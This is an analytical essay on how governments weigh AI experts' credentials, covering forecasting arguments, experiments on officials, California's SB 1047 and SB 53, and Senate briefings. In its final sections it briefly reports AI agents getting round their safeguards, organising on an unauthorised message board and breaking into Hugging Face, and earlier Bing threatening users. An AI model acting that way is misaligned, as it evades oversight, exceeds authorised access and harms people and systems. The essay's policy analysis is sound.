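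### From worried scientists to a real risk

People often argue that the risk is probably real because the most cited scientists are worried. This argument depends on several premises that need separate evidence.

The argument begins with a claim about what the most cited scientists think, but the evidence supports only a claim about what some of them think. Supporting the broader claim would require a poll that chose them without regard to their known opinions and got answers from nearly all of them. Müller and Bostrom's poll came closest, but it is more than a decade old and most of the highly cited authors they invited didn't reply. *If Anyone Builds It* counts more than 300 AI scientists among the people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, but a list of signatures doesn't show what share of the most cited scientists agree.

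The argument also assumes that highly cited scientists judge this risk better than others. Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing that they forecast AI's effects more accurately than less cited colleagues. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts share much the same biases. That is too sweeping as a general claim, given that the nurses succeeded and that both experts and superforecasters beat the public in the forecasting tournament, but it is more plausible about events with no precedent.

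Even a good judge may be worried for reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. Scientists' worry would count for more if they could name the findings behind it, changed their estimates when those findings changed, and had reached their views at least partly independently. Hinton and Bengio worked on the same methods for decades, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two strangers who reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

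The last step depends on how worried these scientists would be if the risk were negligible. Suppose a "real" risk means at least a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, and an official starts out 20% confident that the risk is real. That is odds of 1 to 4. The new odds are the likelihood ratio times the old ones. If the scientists' worry is twice as likely when the risk is real, the result is

2 × 1/4 = 1/2,

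or a confidence of about 33%. The worry would have to be more than four times as likely for "probably real" to follow. An official who started at 50% would need only a ratio above 1. Nobody has measured the actual ratio, so the argument can justify taking the risk more seriously but can't show by itself that the risk is probably real. Sceptics who reason from LeCun's lack of worry to a negligible risk need the same premises about citations, knowledge and independence, and have no better evidence for them.

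## Experiments on how officials weigh experts

Officials have to decide whom to trust on AI even though nobody has shown that highly cited scientists judge its dangers better than others. They may believe a report because a university published it, because its author has a strong record, or because it agrees with what they already thought. These reasons are hard to tell apart outside experiments. A legislator who quotes Hinton may be impressed by his Nobel Prize or his years at Google, or may already have agreed with him. An experimenter can separate the reasons by varying one at random and keeping the others the same.

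### Stories and facts about AI

The experiment closest to AI policy took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes how the two researchers and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly sent each legislator one of six messages. Some contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others contained neutral facts about AI, with fact sheets. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

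Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and the factual emails, which gave expert information, did about as well. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of the legislators sent stories would have.

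Schiff and Schiff call the stories persuasive, but they measured interest, not opinions. A legislator can open a story about a wrongful arrest without changing their mind, and some of the clicks may have come from aides. The "expert information" consisted of facts, not the word of a named scientist, and every email came from the same think tank. The experiment therefore tests only the form of the message. It doesn't show that legislators ignore experts, and it doesn't test the effect of the institution, the individual's record or agreement with a legislator's prior view.

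The emails emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical harm, and both themes worked equally well with legislators of either party. Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more, which suggests that newcomers to the subject are open to outside information. But engagement was also much higher in legislatures with many staff and long sessions than in those with few resources, so the legislatures with the least expertise of their own may be the hardest for outside experts to reach.

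### The same research under different names

The political scientist Carey Doberstein directly tested how a source's institution affects the credibility of its research. In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share income for tax purposes, and rated the credibility of each. For many of the analysts, Doberstein randomly changed the named source without changing the text.

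Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* gives two results from British Columbia, where Doberstein first ran the experiment. Analysts there rated articles on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". A report by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, received the lowest average rating of the minimum-wage articles when it was correctly attributed. When Doberstein attributed it to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. He also attributed a paper by Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, and the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

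A 300% rise in the odds doesn't mean that four times as many analysts believed the report. The odds are the share of analysts who gave at least a certain rating divided by the share who didn't. The first change of label multiplied them by about 4, and the second multiplied them by 0.32. The effect on the number of analysts depends on the starting point, as these invented starting shares show:

| Share who find the research credible under its original label | After the odds rise by 300% | After the odds fall by 68% |
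|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 24% |
| 80% | 94% | 56% |

Doberstein picked these two cases to illustrate differences he describes as "at times extraordinarily large", so the typical effect was probably smaller. Overall, though, analysts clearly gave academic research the most credibility, think tanks less and advocacy groups the least. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein 2017) confirmed the pattern in three more provinces and found that analysts gave much less credibility to sources they saw as ideological.

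UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) quotes him as worrying that officials are "in essence giving academics a free pass". But he also thinks their behaviour makes some sense, because many think tanks reliably reach conclusions that suit their politics. The analysts' reliance on labels is also easier to defend because they saw only short extracts, and people who can't inspect the methods behind a finding have more reason to consider who produced it.

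Both groups read the same text and, because Doberstein assigned the labels at random, should have held a similar mix of opinions about the minimum wage. The gap therefore comes from the institution's name rather than from agreement with the text. But the name also signals the institution's politics, and analysts may have rated the Fraser Institute lower because they disagreed with its other work. Doberstein varied only the institution, so the experiment doesn't show how analysts weigh an individual's record.

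If the same habits apply to AI, civil servants would find a safety report from a non-profit less credible than an identical report from a university. That would put many AI risk researchers at a disadvantage, however good their work. Doberstein didn't test company research, so his results can't show how officials would treat a paper from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The analysts in his study also had no decision to make. A minister's adviser might use a report they had rated "somewhat not credible" if it was the only one available.

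### How officials respond to evidence

Other experimenters gave officials research findings and measured whether their beliefs or policies changed. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for studies with larger samples. The results changed the estimates of all but about a quarter of the officials.

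The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited some of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of doing so by ten percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about

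0.379 × 10 ≈ 4 percentage points.

Reminder letters are a cheap policy that researchers had already tested in randomised trials. No comparable trial exists for extinction, so the mayors' behaviour is a poor guide to how a government would respond to a warning about it. Hjort and colleagues also kept the source of the evidence the same. Researchers from well-known universities, including Harvard and Columbia, organised the session with a trusted association of municipalities, and the paper leaves the credibility of different sources to later research.

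The first Brazilian experiment does provide evidence on prior views, because the officials gave an estimate before they saw a result. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials favoured results that confirmed their opinions, though the data couldn't rule out a modest bias. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested American state and local policymakers. According to Hicks, Bondi and colleagues in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, the policymakers updated their positions in response to expert evidence across party lines, whether it was favourable or unfavourable. Hicks and colleagues reproduced the published results almost perfectly.

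Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined how far people depart from an ideal response to evidence. Their 400 participants came mainly from workshops and offices of two development banks, and only 21% were policymakers. The others were researchers or aid staff. Participants estimated the effect of a programme on school enrolment, saw new results and then estimated it again. The ideal rule is

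new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k = (variance of the old estimate) / (variance of the old estimate + variance of the study result). The variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 4. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 0.5 and the official should move to 3. If it is 9, k is 0.1 and the official should move only to 2.2.

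Vivalt and Coville's participants paid too little attention to how precise the results were. They also changed their estimates more when a programme did better than they had expected than when it did worse. In this setting, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the ideal rule would give, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. The biases didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 84 policymakers, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

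Neglect of uncertainty could matter a great deal for AI, where an official might treat a survey's rough median of 5% as a measured rate. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval, the usual way to show the range of plausible values. Showing the sample size wouldn't solve the problem for AI risk, because surveying 1,580 researchers reduces the error in measuring their opinions but doesn't make those opinions more accurate. It's also unclear whether the preference for good news would make officials too receptive to reassurance about AI or too confident that a proposed safety rule would work.

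Even if officials do trust experts who agree with them, this isn't always bias. Suppose an official thinks a scientist is equally likely to be reliable, and right 90% of the time, or unreliable, and right 50% of the time. The scientist then says that a danger is serious. If the official had given the danger a 10% chance of being serious, the probability that the scientist is reliable should fall to

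(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 26%.

If the official had given it a 90% chance, the same calculation would give 62%. Two officials could therefore read the same testimony and reasonably disagree about how far to trust the scientist who gave it. To isolate the effect of credentials, an experimenter would have to record officials' views of AI risk first and then compare officials who started with similar views.

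### The untested effect of an AI expert's record

No published experiment appears to have tested how officials respond when an AI expert's prizes, citations or employer are varied. The closest one, Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, varied other personal characteristics. Hawkins contacted more than 2,000 Peruvian officials to interest them in a website that summarised over 400 studies. Officials responded far better to American students than to Peruvian ones. The messenger's gender had no effect, and neither did telling officials that others were interested.

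This experiment isolates a characteristic of the person, but it tests nationality rather than scientific record. Officials may have assumed that American students had better universities or more money behind them, in which case they were partly responding to the institution. Still, the experiment shows that officials can respond strongly to a fact about the messenger that doesn't affect the quality of the research.

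An expert may not need to impress most legislators personally. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Adam Zelizer described giving about 75 members of a southern state legislature briefings on randomly chosen bills. Legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a briefing can influence people who never heard it. The case studies in *Troubling translation* (2025) suggest that AI researchers also need relationships with policymakers, as well as simpler explanations of their findings. Because case studies lack random assignment, they can't show whether a relationship made officials trust a researcher or the researcher's record made the relationship possible.

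A direct test would be fairly easy to run without deceiving anyone, because a scientist can have several true credentials. Experimenters could send officials the same short warning by Bengio and randomly introduce him by his Turing Award, his million citations or his post at the non-profit LawZero. A less famous scientist would be better, since officials who know of Bengio would also think of the credentials left out.

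The number of officials needed is also manageable. Suppose 50% of them would agree to meet the scientist under one description and 60% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual standard of significance, each group would need about

16 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.1² = 400 officials.

Comparing two descriptions would therefore take about 800 replies, or one from every nine legislators Schiff and Schiff emailed. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many replies.

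### Public views of AI scientists

Experiments on the public are weaker evidence about officials, who have advisers and professional reasons to read carefully. PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter* describes an experiment in which 1,054 American adults read claims about immigration, taxes, genetically modified food and climate change. The researcher, Reyes Cordova, randomly attributed the claims to a particular kind of expert, to an unspecified "scientist" or to nobody. The labels mattered, and liberals trusted experts more than conservatives did. But the experiment tested only the effect of an expert's profession, so it can't show whether readers would trust a highly cited economist more than an ordinary one.

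Being an AI scientist may even count against someone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports a survey in which a nationally representative sample of American adults rated groups of scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. These views didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more familiar. Opinions of AI were less divided by party than those of science in general or climate science.

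The survey measured attitudes to whole groups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an expert's institution, individual record or agreement with the respondent's prior view. It also didn't separate the people who build AI from those who warn about it. Someone who thinks AI scientists are careless might trust Hinton less because he is one of them, or more because he makes the same criticism.

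## Which experts governments have heard and followed

Nobody in those experiments had to vote on a law for AI developers. Real decisions are better evidence of what officials do, but the reasons behind them are harder to identify. A politician who quotes an eminent scientist may have learned from that scientist or may only have wanted a famous ally. Timing helps to tell these apart, because a briefing can't have produced a position that the politician announced the day before. If a politician accepts something unwelcome after hearing from experts, the experts probably had some influence.

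### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is an unusually good case because scientists with outstanding records campaigned on both sides. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions and to test whether the models could cause critical harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The bill also included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, and protection for employees who reported dangers.

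Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) appealed to their own authority in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, writing that "as some of the experts who understand these systems most" they were confident the risks justified safety testing. Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor, so that description hardly fits him.

Most of their other arguments needed no expertise in AI. They pointed out that the bill had no licensing scheme, and that companies couldn't escape it by leaving California because it covered anyone doing business there. A legislator could check both points by reading the bill. The main claim for which readers had to take the scientists' word was that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and the letter gave no evidence for it.

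In the press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office used citation counts to support his AI bill, calling Hinton and Bengio the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time". The office also cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have more priority, although a researcher could want that and still oppose this bill.

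Opponents of SB 1047 included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom admirers call the "godmother of AI". She argued in an opinion piece that the bill would harm smaller developers and research on openly released models. LeCun also criticised it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The day after Li's piece appeared, CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, promoted it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which described her standing as a scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi and fellow members sided with Li.

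Li's main claim was about the economics of start-ups. Her record in computer vision makes her an authority on how researchers build and share models, but not on how many companies a safety law would put out of business. Both camps therefore relied on eminent computer scientists for a judgement that went well beyond computer science.

Both Li and Pelosi also faced questions about their interests. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress, which her daughter might also want. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had nothing to do with elections. These possible conflicts of interest make Pelosi's appeal to Li weak evidence that Li persuaded her, but they don't refute either woman's arguments.

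The bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, but Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message named no individual scientist on either side. He began by praising California as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

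Newsom agreed with the scientists that there was a problem to solve and that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he rejected the bill's remedy, which he said was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The veto therefore doesn't show that he trusted Li more than Hinton. He could have believed Hinton about the danger and still thought the bill badly designed, or he could have wanted to protect an important industry.

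Newsom cited credentials the same day, when he announced what would replace the bill. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) names three people who would help develop safeguards. It describes Li, again, as the "godmother of AI", Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and Jennifer Tour Chayes as a dean at Berkeley. Wiener also cited experts, telling KQED that he had worked with "some of the most brilliant AI experts in the world". Newsom may have picked Li because his administration already worked with her institute, as his staff said the project built on a partnership that followed a 2023 executive order. Her appointment could also look like a reward for opposing the bill.

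### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom's expert group didn't quite endorse his veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither supported nor opposed any particular bill, but it reported that evidence of two dangers had grown since the veto: AI helping novices make biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Most of this evidence came from the AI companies' own reports. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary.

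In August 2024 Bengio and colleagues predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would look even more clearly mistaken "within a year". The California report, published ten months later, partly supports their prediction. The evidence of risk had increased, but that doesn't prove that the bill would have reduced the risk.

The group was eminent, but all 23 people whom the report credits as leaders, writers or advisers came from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that Cuéllar runs. They didn't all share Li's position. One adviser, Dawn Song, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The 24 reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had written in favour of SB 1047, and Narayanan, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

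Bengio also influenced the report less visibly, because its account of AI's abilities and risks builds directly on the International AI Safety Report, a large scientific review that he chairs. His endorsement had failed to get a bill signed, but the review shaped how Newsom's own advisers described the danger.

Newsom's staff publicized the group's standing. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office announced in the headline that Newsom "taps the nation's top experts", and contrasted them with a president whom it accused of gutting protections. Three months later, on the first anniversary of the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the experts' report a "roadmap" that the law had built on.

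The law resembles the experts' report, which recommended public transparency, whistleblower protection and a reporting system for harmful events. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), large developers must publish a framework explaining how they follow recognised standards. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives companies and the public a way to report serious safety incidents to the state.

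But Wiener had already proposed whistleblower protection and CalCompute in SB 1047, so those parts of SB 53 didn't originate with the group. The clearest change from the first bill was that SB 53 moved away from compulsory testing and precautions towards disclosure. The experts had favoured transparency, and the industry also found it easier to accept. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the earlier bill as Silicon Valley lobbyists' top target. Newsom's advisers may have convinced him that disclosure was better policy, or their report may have given him a respectable reason to sign what the companies would tolerate.

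The scientists' endorsements can't explain the two bills' different outcomes, because the same people supported both. In a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Russell urged Newsom to sign SB 53, and Encode, an advocacy group, published support from Hinton and Bengio. Hinton had also gained a Nobel Prize, announced nine days after the veto. The bill's content and the amount of evidence had changed, and the governor now had a report he had commissioned. Two bills are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

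A third law is somewhat better evidence of the group's influence. The experts had also recommended independent evaluation of AI systems, which is not among the duties that Newsom's staff listed for SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for such evaluations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a statement from his office that it put one of the panel's main recommendations into law. But he also mentioned that week's news of threats from AI agents, and a legislator who wanted independent testing anyway would have had good reason to cite the panel.

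### How a standard of evidence favours some experts

Newsom demanded that policy be "based on empirical evidence and science." Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a demand favors some experts over others. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to requiring strong evidence of harm before any regulation, because the available evidence covers some dangers much better than others. An expert on a danger that is new, or that only a company can observe, may therefore fail a standard that an expert on an equally great but better-measured danger can meet.

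Some evidence is missing because companies don't share it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it. Some effects are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but they have more trouble detecting subtler prejudices in how it associates words, which remain after developers have trained it to stop the insults.

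Events without precedent are the hardest case. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A short calculation shows how little the record proved. If every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still be

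0.9⁹ ≈ 39%.

Nine safe flights are some evidence of safety, but they can't rule out a danger that nobody would accept.

Casper and colleagues also doubt that researchers are neutral judges of what to measure. They cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which found that the papers overwhelmingly expressed values related to performance and seldom mentioned users' rights or ethical principles, and a study which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. If companies pay for much of the research, counting only published research gives them some control over what officials hear.

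One of their examples, which is relevant to California, is a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers called for science-based AI policy and a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen, including Li, Percy Liang and Ion Stoica, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. A later update added only a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

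All three later contributed to the California report, Li as a leader, Liang as an adviser and Stoica as a reviewer. Its lists of contributors again give only their universities, but should have included these ties too. Despite the ties, the report didn't favour waiting. Bommasani, who had also led the 2024 article, recommended with his colleagues that companies disclose more. They counted simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence alongside observed harm. For example, they wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

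That example is less helpful than it looks because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to extinction forecasts because no such theory exists for AI. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the industry campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, but the danger turned out to be real in all of these cases. A fair comparison would also include warnings that proved false, where waiting for evidence saved money and trouble.

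They want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study risks, and they list 15 such goals. This avoids part of the dispute, because an official can require a company to report accidents without first deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right. The reports would be useful either way, but whether a ban or a long pause would be useful depends on who is right.

### Witnesses before Congress

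Congress has heard from a wider range of people than California's governor appointed, but has acted less on what they said. In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. In July it heard Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun testified to another Senate committee in September. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, also held nine closed forums that autumn. The first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, and union and civil rights leaders.

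Senators heard prize-winning scientists from both sides, but people got seats at the most prominent forum more for running a company or representing a large group than for their publications. These examples aren't a systematic count, and even a full count of witnesses by credential would measure access, not influence, since committees often invite people whose views they already know. Congress passed no comprehensive law on AI safety after these meetings.

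In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chose different experts for a bipartisan Senate briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, a briefing first reported by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, and noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Hinton had by far the strongest scientific record of the three. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has argued for caution for years. Cotra had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

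Sanders described the speakers as some of the world's leading experts, but they included no well-known sceptic. The senators therefore couldn't follow Goldman's advice to watch experts answer an informed opponent.

NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that Hinton told members of Congress they had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". His deadline would be hard to score as a forecast. If Congress did nothing and September 2027 passed without a disaster, Hinton could still believe that the chance to keep control had gone.

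The briefing can't explain Sanders's own position, because he had announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI the day before, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill a week after the briefing, with a plan for a new federal agency. Hinton may have influenced Sanders in earlier years, but at the briefing he was helping to persuade others of something Sanders already believed.

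It is unclear whether he succeeded. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Sanders afterwards described a growing sense of urgency among members of Congress, but Sanders had organised the event and had reason to call it a success. Representative Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down dangerous systems. In Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, Lieu cites the breach as proof that imagined risks can become real. NDTV Profit described substantive regulation in the Senate as still stalled.

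House Speaker Mike Johnson is the clearest contrary case. He told CNN that he supported safeguards but that companies, not Congress, should police safety, because a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. WYSO describes the Trump administration as a consistent champion of AI. Hinton's record does little to answer Johnson's argument, because Johnson could accept everything Hinton says about the technology and still fear China more. The relevant experts would then be people who study Chinese AI policy or know how to verify a treaty.

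Support for curbs on AI doesn't always come from trust in scientists. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke after Sanders at the same event and also demanded restrictions. He said "We're not doomers" and complained about the arrogance of technology leaders. He wanted Chinese nationals out of American AI laboratories, while Sanders hoped for a treaty with China, a disagreement that no estimate of extinction risk would settle.

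### Expert bodies with written criteria

A politician who picks three speakers can pick three who agree. Bodies with published rules for membership limit this freedom, though somebody still has to apply the rules. Three of them matter most for AI:

| Body | Who chooses | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union's scientific panel | The European Commission | Scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work carefully and objectively |
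| The United Nations' International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Outstanding expertise in AI or related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women |
| The International AI Safety Report's advisory panel | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Nomination by one of these governments or organisations |

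The EU's criteria come from Article 68 of its AI Act, and the UN's come from the resolution that created its panel. Neither text sets a minimum number of papers or citations, or requires candidates to say how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone with a modest h-index but deep knowledge of how to test AI systems could qualify under either set of criteria.

The two bodies treat company staff differently. The EU requires its experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems, which rules out employees of the leading laboratories. The UN panel includes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. The EU's rule protects its advice from commercial pressure but excludes the people who see unreleased systems. Including company staff gives the UN panel some of that knowledge but also exposes it to suspicion of commercial influence.

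Concerned and sceptical scientists have worked together on these bodies. Bengio led the 96 experts behind the International AI Safety Report, whose senior advisers included Hinton and Narayanan. Bommasani and colleagues praised it for recording where the experts disagreed as well as where they agreed. For example, the experts disagreed over whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and found partial evidence for each.

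Bengio is also a co-chair of the UN panel, so officials shouldn't treat the same warning from both bodies as two independent opinions. His control is limited because a group that includes his critics has to agree on the wording, but a chair can influence which questions the group takes up.

These bodies only advise. The EU panel comes closest to having power, because the AI Act lets it formally alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk across the Union. The Commission then decides what to do. The International AI Safety Report has no such role, but its use in California shows how it can influence policy. Legislators' advisers there needed a summary of the evidence that neither side could easily dismiss as partisan, and 30 countries had backed this one.

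### Influence without a long publication record

Many of the people who shape AI policy have few academic papers. In California's legislature, the outside groups that back a bill are called its official sponsors. SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The famous scientists Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill, but sponsors usually have more to do with a bill's text than endorsers do.

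Experts also enter government through fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, places and supports people with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A fellow who drafts questions for a hearing may affect it more than a witness who speaks for five minutes. Critics worry that this lets a funder concerned about extinction bring its own priorities into government. The fellows' influence is hard to measure because they work in private and because offices choose whom to accept, so a senator who takes on a specialist in AI risk was probably already interested in the subject.

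Cotra's invitation to the Senate shows a third route to being heard by government. She was not in the ranking of existential-risk authors by papers, but Sanders invited her alongside a Nobel laureate after she had found out what OpenAI's agents did. Her authority was narrow but arguably the most relevant to the senators of anyone there, because she could describe an event that had happened and other investigators could check her account.

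Former company staff claim authority from what they saw at work. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI think it may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. An engineer who left Google DeepMind in July warned that it might already be too late. Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but he knows no better than they do whether they were right. Outsiders also can't easily check how many of them he was speaking for.

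Members of the UN panel responded coolly. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Barral answered a question about Coxon by saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her remark might carry less weight on its own because her employer has an obvious interest in calm, but Bengio, who fears existential risk himself, made a similar point. He wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly". The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, objected to framing the danger as either the end of everything or nothing much.

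AI insiders' warnings may have had more effect on their employers than on governments. WYSO reports that these warnings, together with worries about data centres and AI's growing influence, led the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to call for slower development. Chief executives can get a hearing from any government without publishing a paper. Their calls for restraint go against their companies' short-term interest in selling more powerful systems, unless they expect a slowdown to hurt their rivals more.

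Some legislators have started to rely less on the reputations of experts. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes how Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to pace their work until safety research catches up, with independent verification. Two years earlier, Wiener had cited Hinton's and Bengio's citation ranks to promote his bill. This time he and his colleagues pointed to new reports that OpenAI's agents had got round their safeguards, organised themselves on an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face.
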